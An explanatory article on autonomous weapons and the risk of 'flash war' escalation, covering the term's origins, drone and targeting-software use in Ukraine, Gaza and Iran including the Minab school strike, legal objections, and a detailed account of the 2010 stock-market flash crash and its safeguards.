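# Autonomous Weapons, Flash-Crash Escalation and Other Long-Term Risks of AI in War

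## What the question is and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple versions have existed for decades, mostly guns and missiles that protect ships and bases from incoming fire. Since 2014, diplomats have discussed more advanced ones in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Much of that discussion has been about the people these weapons might wrongly kill. There is less work on what happens when the automated weapons of two hostile states meet.

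The idea of flash-crash escalation in war comes from finance. A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices, amplified by automated trading and often quickly reversed. On 6 May 2010, for example, US share prices fell by almost a tenth within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in, and then recovered most of the loss. The military counterpart would be a flash war, in which interacting automated systems start or widen fighting before people can intervene.

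The question is whether automated weapons on two sides could drive each other into a fight that nobody chose (a flash war), and how much that possibility should weigh against the harm that autonomous weapons and related software do now. The two are hard to compare because the evidence is lopsided. Investigators can count dead civilians, but no flash war is on record, so nobody can work out from past cases how often one would happen. The argument has to rely on mechanisms, near misses and analogies. Even people who agree on all of those may disagree about how much attention a rare but very large loss deserves.

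### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. Gubrud (2014), in *Stopping killer robots*, described them as robots that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement ("engage" means attack). Gubrud campaigns against these weapons, but the Pentagon, a potential buyer, used nearly the same words in a 2012 directive quoted by Altmann and Sauer (2017) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Crootof (2015), a lawyer, complained in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that nobody had yet put forward a coherent definition from the standpoint of the law of armed conflict, and that people were confusing legal, ethical and political arguments as a result.

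The functional definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on the weapon's intelligence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, made this point to delegates in Geneva in April 2015, when he worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In his *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), which CNAS published, he observed that a toaster and a mine are both very simple automatic devices but perform different tasks. The task that defines an autonomous weapon is choosing the particular target.

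A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode tracks incoming missiles and fires at whatever matches its settings. A sailor switches the mode on but does not pick the missile, so the gun counts as a narrow kind of autonomous weapon. A loitering munition is a missile that circles over an area until it has a target. It is autonomous if its software picks the target, but not if an operator watching a video feed does. An outside observer may be unable to tell which is the case. A remotely flown drone such as the American Reaper falls outside the definition because, as CNAS's *The Morality of Robotic War* (2015) explains, a person pilots it and decides whether to fire.

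A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. For example, a program might search aerial video for rocket launchers and give an officer a ranked list. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon. The definition includes the word "formally" because the officer may study the list or just sign it.

Some writers would exclude the ship's gun as automatic rather than autonomous. Altmann and Sauer use "automatic" for systems that sit in one place or on a ship or trailer and repeat pre-programmed actions against inanimate targets. They keep "autonomous" for machines that will operate for long periods in open, unstructured surroundings and attack a wider range of targets, including vehicles with people in them. They admit that many systems fall between the two, such as a defensive system that automatically fires back at the source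 of incoming fire, where there are probably people. Scharre doubts that there is a line at all. In the CNAS presentation, he treated automatic, automated, autonomous and intelligent as points on one scale of complexity, and reasonable people will disagree about where to put the boundary.

The number of autonomous weapons in use depends on how the term is defined. In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for the Geneva delegates, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) reported that more than 30 nations already operated "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". Two years later, Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapon systems were not yet operational. Yet both texts acknowledge the same missile defences, which are autonomous weapons by the functional definition. The interesting differences are in where they operate, for how long, and against what.

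"Swarm" is also used loosely. Strictly, a swarm consists of many uncrewed vehicles that use software to coordinate with one another, like the 103 small Perdix drones that the US Department of Defense demonstrated in October 2016. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* applies the word to the 18 drones that struck Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 together with seven cruise missiles. Under the strict definition, that attack was a large salvo because, as the article notes, the drones did not communicate to pick their own targets.

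### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon has a human in the loop if it must wait for a person to approve each attack. It has a human on the loop if it attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. The arrangement depends on how a crew operates the weapon as much as on the weapon itself, and a single system can offer more than one.

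The US Patriot air defence system has one mode that requires human approval for every shot and another that fires automatically, and both failed during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Scharre's 2016 CNAS paper *Autonomous weapons operational risk* describes the two cases. On 24 March, the software of a battery that required human approval mistook a British Tornado for a missile. The operator accepted the identification, and the battery fired and killed the Tornado's crew. Army researchers blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. On 2 April, the radar of another battery, which was in auto-fire mode, showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator brought the system to "ready", perhaps unaware that in this mode "ready" amounted to an order to fire, and the resulting shot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

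So "in the loop" describes who has the authority to decide, but not how much deciding that person does. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that senior American officers commonly talk of keeping humans in the loop, but that official US policy does not require it.

### Escalation, feedback and stability

Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict, and it comes in three kinds:

- Deliberate: a government bombs its enemy's power stations in order to show that it is willing to go further.
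- Inadvertent: an air force destroys a radar that it takes for an ordinary one, without knowing that the enemy also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack. The strike was intended, and the line it crossed was invisible to the attacker.
- Accidental: a software fault makes a patrol drone sink a coastguard vessel that nobody meant to attack.

A flash war would be inadvertent or accidental, though autonomous weapons make the two harder to tell apart. A commander who activates one intends it to attack something but does not intend any particular attack. "Inadvertent" is the better term if the weapon works as designed and hits something the enemy regards as off limits, and "accidental" is better if it mistakes a radar echo for a target and fires. The distinction matters because knowing more about the enemy's limits helps prevent inadvertent escalation but does little about a faulty sensor.

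Whether one shot leads to a hundred depends on feedback gain, the size of the reaction that one unit of action provokes. If the gain is one or above, a disturbance does not die out by itself. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) gives a harmless example from Amazon, where two booksellers used algorithms to price a textbook on fly genetics. One always charged 1.27059 times its competitor's price, and the other always charged 0.9983 times the first seller's price. Each full round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, the product of the two numbers. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after about 52 rounds, and this one was priced at roughly $23.6 million in April 2011. Neither rule is absurd on its own, and prices would not have spiraled if the product had been below one.

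The booksellers had no circuit breaker, which is a rule that automatically halts activity when a set limit is crossed. Stock exchanges have them. Several writers on autonomous weapons propose that people do this job, as "human circuit breakers", which would work only if people could act quickly enough.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The classic threat to it during the Cold War was the missile with several independently aimed warheads. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, so each side had a reason to strike first and to fear that the other would. Each side would have had 10 to 30 minutes of warning at best. The best protection is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, because an attacker then gains nothing by striking first.

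Strategic stability is the condition in which rivals, above all nuclear ones, feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. Altmann and Sauer divide instability into crisis instability and arms-race instability, and expect autonomous weapons to worsen both. Scharre and colleagues are less sure, noting that automated air and missile defences could make an attack less tempting. Scharre has also suggested that states agree on "rules of the road" for autonomous weapons. Such rules could be a confidence-building measure, meaning a step short of arms limits, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of unwanted war.

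### Where the phrase "flash war" comes from

The earliest datable uses of "flash war" fall within a few days of each other, around the opening of the Geneva meeting of April 2015. The CNAS primer written for that meeting compared autonomous weapons with the trading programs of 2010 but did not use the phrase. On 13 April, Scharre closed his presentation to the delegates by remarking that a "flash war" would benefit no one. Alexander Velez-Green's Defense One essay (2015), which warns that autonomous weapons "could start a 'flash war'", came out at about the same time. Its exact date is uncertain, since a blog noted it under 12 April and CNAS listed it on 14 April. Velez-Green was then a research intern in the CNAS programme that Scharre directed, so the essay and the presentation are hardly independent.

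Gubrud also has some claim to the idea. Writing from Geneva that week for The New Atlantis (2015), he too used "flash war" and recalled drawing the analogy with the crash at a recent CNAS roundtable that Scharre had hosted. He added that critics like himself had been talking about the danger of interacting weapons for years, but he did not say that he had coined the phrase. Peter Asaro also cited the crash as a warning in Stanford CIS's *Keep 'Killer Robots' off the Battlefield, Canada Urged*. Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the group Gubrud spoke for in Geneva. Most likely, the comparison circulated among a small set of people who knew and argued with each other, and the phrase was in public use by the middle of April 2015, though who said it first is unknown.

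Scharre did the most to spread the term "flash war". He titled one of the four opening parts of his book *Army of None* "Flash War", and in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) he added that regulators can take a share offline when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. Later writers repeat this point most often. In November of that year, three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), stretched the term to cover a war in which neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Their article opens with an imagined flash war in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange.

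The phrase has since spread to the wider discussion of catastrophic AI risk. Scharre used it again on the 80,000 Hours podcast when discussing swarms of thousands of drones on each side, which he thought were several decades away. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that if trading programs could behave so unexpectedly in a closely regulated market, military systems could do the same on the battlefield. All of these arguments rely on analogy, so the growing number of mentions is not evidence of how likely the event is.

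### Two groups of concerns

People who want limits on autonomous weapons have different concerns. The near-term ones are civilian harm, legality and accountability, which all involve international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. That law includes duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to keep civilian harm proportionate. Critics doubt that software can do either. They also ask who answers for an unlawful killing, since, as Altmann and Sauer note, nobody can court-martial a machine. Scharre and colleagues reply that no specific provision of the law prohibits autonomous weapons, and that their legality depends on how they are used.

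The long-term concerns are runaway escalation, cheap mass killing, more frequent wars, seizures of power and loss of human control. *Stopping killer robots and other future threats* (Payne, 2015) reproduces a passage from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that covers several of them. Governments might fight more wars if fewer of their own soldiers died, and tyrants could turn the machines on their own people when human soldiers refused to obey. Loss of control is a broader worry. At a 2015 meeting in Geneva, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wondered whether it made sense to start by arming a technology that people may later struggle to control.

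Humanitarian and strategic concerns can lead to opposite judgments of the same weapon. Scharre told delegates in Geneva that "some things are legal and moral, but unwise", and gave the example of an autonomous weapon that hunts submarines. Few civilians are under water, so a humanitarian lawyer has comparatively little to object to, but someone worried about strategic stability may find it among the most troubling weapons of all.

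Still, the two groups differ mainly in emphasis, and their labels are a little misleading about time. The Patriot failures belong to both groups because they killed three people in 2003, and the same faults between hostile forces could have started a larger conflict. The worry that governments will go to war more easily is a long-range one, but the victims would include the civilians whom humanitarian law exists to protect. A "longer-horizon" event also need not be decades away. Scharre's war of rival swarms may be, but Velez-Green's 2015 scenario needed only two countries with automated cyber defences, each programmed to hack back.

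## How autonomous weapons are used now and the harms they cause

A person still picks the target in most attacks that involve AI, and the exceptions are hard to confirm. Anews, a Turkish broadcaster, noted after the Geneva conference of November 2026 that public information does not always show how much humans took part in a given attack. Most of the available information comes from the armies and companies involved, which have reasons to exaggerate their technology to buyers and play it down to lawyers.

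### Drones in Ukraine

Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a Ukrainian drone and its operator before the drone reaches its target, so many Ukrainian drones now have a function called "target lock". A person finds the target, chooses it and marks it for the drone's camera, and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which retells a Business Insider report. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that all systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a considerable extent". His wording allows for some autonomy, but target lock by itself does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the particular target.

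VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report, describes one such attack near the Russian-held border village of Borysivka. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a semi-autonomous drone, the Bumblebee, towards a warehouse where a Russian drone crew seemed to be hiding. His navigator checked the image against a digital map and confirmed the target, and Lipa switched control to the software. The drone lost contact near the ground and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt. The manufacturer's documents credit the Bumblebee with more than 1,000 combat flights, whether or not they hit a target. According to VTC News, drones that people fly all the way to the target still cause most of the casualties.

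Ukraine also uses drones against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov claimed that one new system automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. The operator still watches the incoming aircraft, selects one and orders the strike, so the remaining 5% includes the decision to attack. Censor.NET reported Fedorov's claim under the headline *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. The headline of TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* also describes drones that hunt "alone", but the article says that people choose the target. According to TechRadar, nobody has published an independent technical assessment, and little is known about the real kill rate beyond what Ukrainian officials claim.

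Humans may not keep approving each target. UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*, based on a New York Times report, describes a demonstration in which SkyFall's software spotted a decoy Shahed drone long before the pilot did. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month and that the main problem is a shortage of trained operators. If that is right, approving targets one by one will soon limit how many interceptors Ukraine can use, and commanders will want one person to approve many attacks at once, or to attack without human approval.

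Some Ukrainian weapons may already have attacked targets that no person selected. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones to Russian air bases in trucks and said they hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the airfields, but software may have selected the individual aircraft. This account comes from Ukraine, which was keen to publicize the attack's success.

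In *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert tells the Ukrainian agency UNN that an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself, even without contact with the operator. A drone used this way is an autonomous weapon by the functional definition. UNN's experts still think it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, and they warn that an error on a long independent flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

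### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026, General Francis Donovan, who leads US military operations in Central America, South America and the Caribbean, ordered the creation of an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Department of War's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* officially announced the order. The command is to use "autonomous, semiautonomous and unmanned platforms" against drug cartels and other threats, and to help after natural disasters. The announcement does not specify what these machines would decide for themselves. Military Times' *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit* (2026) pointed out that it also gave no date for the command to become operational.

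Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says in *What happens when war gets automated?* that the new command makes "slaughterbots" (small killer drones) a permanent part of military conflict. That seems premature, since a command is a staff with a budget and a mission, and this one was still working out what expertise it needed.

On 30 September, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a larger body with almost the same name for the whole US military. The Pentagon hopes to launch it by October 2027 and needs approval from Congress, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'* (Weeks, 2026).

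### Do two opposing sides have weapons that may fire at each other without approval?

Public evidence does not establish that they do. The argument about flash wars depends on this more than on any other fact about current weapons.

Missile defences are a partial exception, since two enemies may well have theirs in automatic mode at the same time. But these weapons fire only at incoming objects, so two ships with defensive guns in automatic mode can face each other indefinitely without either gun firing, unless one gun's system misidentifies something harmless as a missile.

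The war in Ukraine comes closest to a real case of autonomous weapons in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Russia's Lancet as a loitering munition that identifies targets independently, though it also says the Lancet only "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting. The paper lists the Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout drone as deployed. Its list relies on public data from 2019 to 2024 and includes software that only advises commanders, so being listed does not prove that an army lets a weapon attack without approval. The paper notes that the same munition may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that the software carries out, depending on the mission.

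Other observers disagree about how far the use of autonomous weapons has gone. Founders Pledge calls slaughterbots a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields and mentions early reports of a drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and fires. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whose forces would use such a drone, said it was only a matter of time before drones fight drones and attack people on their own. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still described a race towards such weapons in September 2026.

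Some drones on both sides have probably found their own targets at times after losing contact. Still, a person launches each attack drone, and the drone destroys itself when it hits. For the enemy to respond, another person has to launch another drone, so the exchange can go no faster than the crews can launch. A flash war would instead require weapons on both sides that stand ready and have permission to respond to each other's moves, and nobody has shown that two enemies have these now.

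### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The worst documented harm involves decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves. Founders Pledge, which campaigns against automated war, reports second-hand and in a single sentence that an AI-enabled "mass assassination factory" in Gaza let the Israeli military identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. Founders Pledge gives no error rate and does not say what officers checked before they approved a strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues classify Lavender, a system the Israeli military uses, as command and targeting software rather than as a weapon. So the software proposed targets and people attacked them, but this evidence does not show how much thought officers gave each approval.

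The US campaign against Iran is better documented. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which collects satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence in one place. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites the Washington Post as reporting that Maven generated and prioritised targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites reports by the Wall Street Journal and Axios that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which US forces used to assess intelligence and plan strikes. Hiebert does not connect Claude with any particular strike.

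### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its report by mid-October. Most of the details come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, and other outlets have repeated them.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019, a US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database planners used to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later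 years but did not correct that database, which still described it as a military site.

The campaign's pace then left little time to find the mistake. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports. Some staff showed automation bias by relying on Maven to catch old or contradictory intelligence, which it failed to do. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian surroundings before an attack, and none of their members reviewed the site.

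There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. As far as anyone has shown, the missiles went where people had sent them. The school was misidentified because nobody corrected an old label and the process let each person assume that someone or something else had checked.

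The number of dead is uncertain. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article republished by The Straits Times, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's (2026) *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* reports that the prosecutor in Minab counted 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a teacher's unborn child. The prosecutor works for a government at war with the United States, but his figures are close to Bloomberg's.

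Minab is therefore not an example of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are closer to that. But an autonomous weapon would also need to be given a description of its target, and that description could be ten years out of date.

### The humanitarian objections

International humanitarian law protects people largely according to what they are doing, which is hard to tell from an image. An army may attack enemy soldiers, but not those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the AI in drones compares a camera image with stored examples and steers towards the match, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A tank still matches the stored examples while its crew is climbing out with their hands up. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies should use them only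 where nearly everything in range is military. That reply is convincing for interceptors that attack Shahed drones over open country, but not for weapons that hunt people in towns.

Proportionality is harder still for software to judge. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge may depend on whether an enemy column will cross it tomorrow, which a camera on the weapon cannot detect. Anews reported that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments. A commander could instead make the judgment before launch, for a given area and period. This works for a missile that searches a patch of sea for ten minutes, but less well for one that circles a suburb all afternoon, because the civilians there will have moved since the commander looked.

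Both problems get worse if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike, and the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that this makes it difficult to limit the effects on civilians. Modern AI makes prediction harder, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, because a model's performance can collapse in conditions that differ from its training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. In their example, a targeting model trained on data from forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Armies may miss such failures in peacetime, since they test weapons in a few familiar places and cannot easily inspect how a model reaches its output. These failures are a reason for more testing, but they would not justify a ban if testing turned out to be good enough.

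The objection about accountability is that there may be no one to hold responsible for an unlawful killing, because the commander did not choose the victim, the programmer did not foresee the situation, and the manufacturer sold a product that met its specification. Supporters answer that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do is already to blame for releasing it. Reckless commanders may well be liable under the law, but it is less clear how the law can deal with a careful commander whose weapon fails in a new way.

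Minab complicates this argument, because human decision-makers do not guarantee accountability either. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its finding is not binding. People made every decision that led to the strike, and more than seven months later the Pentagon had still not published who made which mistake. Keeping a person in charge makes it possible to hold somebody responsible, but a government must also be willing to do so.

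The remaining objection is that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, even if they never make a mistake. If software kills a man because a sensor reading matched a stored profile, no person has considered whether he should die. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, lists dignity among the things at stake but does not argue the point. An obvious reply is that an artillery crew does not consider its victims individually either, and that a dead civilian's family might have preferred a weapon that made fewer mistakes. Critics can respond that the crew at least decided to fire at that place and time. How much this difference matters is a moral question that can't be settled by testing the weapon.

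Better technology would answer only some of these objections. According to Hiebert, Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could ensure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Better engineering could in principle meet that condition, but it would not satisfy someone who objects on grounds of dignity.

### Could such weapons be more careful than soldiers?

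Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could avoid some of the ways people behave badly in war. Soldiers sometimes shoot because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a dead friend. A machine has no life to protect, so its makers could program it to hold fire until a target is confirmed, even if waiting meant losing the machine. It could also record everything it did, which would help investigators. Software could compare far more information than a tired officer and detect signs of civilian use, such as a football pitch painted beside a supposed barracks.

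A little evidence supports this last point. After the Minab strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. This is a single anonymous account with no error rate, but it is an example of software checking people. The tools support a human decision, so they strengthen the case for better decision-support systems but not for weapons that choose targets on their own.

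Ukraine's interceptors are the best practical example of automation that may spare civilians. They destroy Shahed drones, which carry no people, before they can hit targets such as apartment blocks. But there is no independent assessment of how often the interceptors succeed, and TechRadar notes that decoys, friendly drones and civilian aircraft could make the task harder. Target lock may also help, since a drone that stays on the target a person chose seems safer for bystanders than one that loses its signal and falls at random, though nobody appears to have measured this effect.

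An independent comparison of how often soldiers and autonomous weapons attack the wrong people under similar conditions would settle the matter, but no army involved in these wars appears to have published one. There is even less evidence of restraint, because restraint depends on what a government tells its engineers to build. A weapon set to fire only when a target's identity is certain will sometimes let the enemy escape or shoot first, and an army that is losing will be tempted to relax that requirement.

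## The flash crash of 2010 and how markets stop such crashes

People who fear a flash war mostly argue from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, but they are often wrong about who started it. Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff published the standard account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

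### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole US stock market or to protect against a fall. Prices had been swinging more than usual all day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It left the job to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

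The program's rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. But volume includes every sale, so a contract sold five times in a few seconds counts five times. Every extra 10,000 contracts traded raised the program's quota by 900, even if nobody wanted to keep them.

The first buyers included high-speed traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:41 the high-speed traders held about 3,300 contracts, more than they wanted, and over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000 of them while the price kept falling.

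High-speed traders then began trading mostly with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts and still had 40,000 to sell.

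At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where all E-minis trade, paused the market for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (Journal of Finance, 2017), explains that the safeguard tripped if a cascade of orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange carried none of them out. It then set a new price by auction, as it did every morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

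Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going on, but it is a long time for a trading program, and it let buy orders collect before the next sale.

Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to turn them back on. Sell orders kept arriving, many from ordinary investors who had left instructions to sell if a price dropped below a certain level. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that no dealer had expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and so were most shares. The exchanges and the brokers' own regulator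 later agreed to cancel those trades.

### Did high-speed traders cause the crash?

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the crash on computers and high-speed trading, according to an early presentation by Kirilenko and colleagues. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, in its warning about flash wars, still calls high-speed algorithms the "primary drivers" and wrongly attributes this finding to the regulators. The regulators concluded that the mutual fund's sale set off the crash, and that high-speed traders first absorbed some of the selling and then added to it.

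Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the CFTC, had a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked the 16 most active of those that bought and sold all day while holding little, and called these the high-speed traders. They then compared, second by second, how the group's holdings changed with the price. The high-speed traders' pattern during the fall was nearly the same as on the previous three days. The pattern did change for the slower market makers, which also buy and sell all day but trade much less often.

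The high-speed traders traded much as they did every day, which did not help in a crash. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors sold about 34,000 more contracts to get out than other investors bought to hold. The firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers could not have absorbed a gap that large, and they had no obligation to try.

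High-speed traders' ordinary behaviour may also have sped up the fall. On the three normal days studied, they made about 34% of the sales that took up an existing offer to buy, but 55% of the last hundred such sales before the price dropped a step. They quickly took the last offers to buy at the old price, leaving slower sellers with a lower one. Kirilenko and colleagues found similar behaviour on 6 May, the day of the crash.

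Versions of the study differ on whether high-speed traders amplified the crash. The draft of May 2011 concluded that they did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The draft of May 2014 said that they did not cause it but contributed to it. The published paper notes that the sale of about 2,000 contracts coincided with further large falls, but makes no claim about cause, because prices and holdings affect each other. The regulators' view was broadly that high-speed traders amplified the crash but did not start it. The published statistics are consistent with that view but do not prove it.

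Accounts of the trigger also differ. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) partly blames a small trader who placed large orders that he meant to cancel, a form of manipulation known as spoofing. The regulators' 2010 account does not mention him. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind.

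These accounts can all be true even if no program malfunctioned. The mutual fund's program sold at the rate its users had set, and the high-speed programs kept their holdings small, as their owners wanted. Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

### How feedback multiplies a fall

The feedback gain, g, determines how far such a fall goes. Suppose that a price falls by one unit, and that this makes traders sell enough to push it down by a further g. The second fall triggers more sales and a third fall of g × g, and so on. The total is

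1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), for g below one.

This is because everything after the first unit is the same series multiplied by g. If the total is T, then T = 1 + gT, so T = 1/(1 − g).

If each fall is half the size of the one before (g = 0.5), the falls are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and they add up to twice the first fall. If g is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first fall. If g is 1 or more, prices keep falling until something stops them, such as a trading halt or sellers having nothing left to sell.

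The total fall is very sensitive to g when g is close to one. Cutting g from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total fall, from 10 to 5, but cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 only reduces the total from 2 to about 1.7. A safeguard can therefore make a crash much smaller without removing the feedback altogether.

The gain g depends on how much traders sell when the price drops by one unit and how much the price drops for each contract they sell. The second quantity must have risen steeply on 6 May, because a sale that would hardly have mattered in the morning was large compared with the 1,050 contracts that buyers still wanted. A market can thus go from a safe gain to a dangerous one within minutes, even if every trader keeps to the same rules. The formula with a fixed g is therefore only a simplified picture of a real crash. The published study does not estimate g.

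The gain doesn't determine how long each round takes. With g at 0.9, nine-tenths of the total fall takes 22 rounds, which is about three weeks at one round a day and 22 seconds at one round a second. A smaller gain can therefore do more damage than a larger one if the rounds are too fast for anyone to notice. The two Amazon booksellers' programs had a gain above one, but according to Chiodo and Müller they repriced only once a day, which gave one of the sellers weeks to notice and switch the program off.

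### The safeguards

US exchanges have had rules for market-wide trading halts since the crash of October 1987. The fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger a halt under the rules at the time, and regulators have since lowered the thresholds. A drop of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, a drop of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a drop of 20% ends trading for the day. The two 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the day.

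Price bands limit sudden moves in individual stocks. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in a stock if its price moved too far. The present version, introduced in 2013, blocks any trade too far from the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average during most of the day. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

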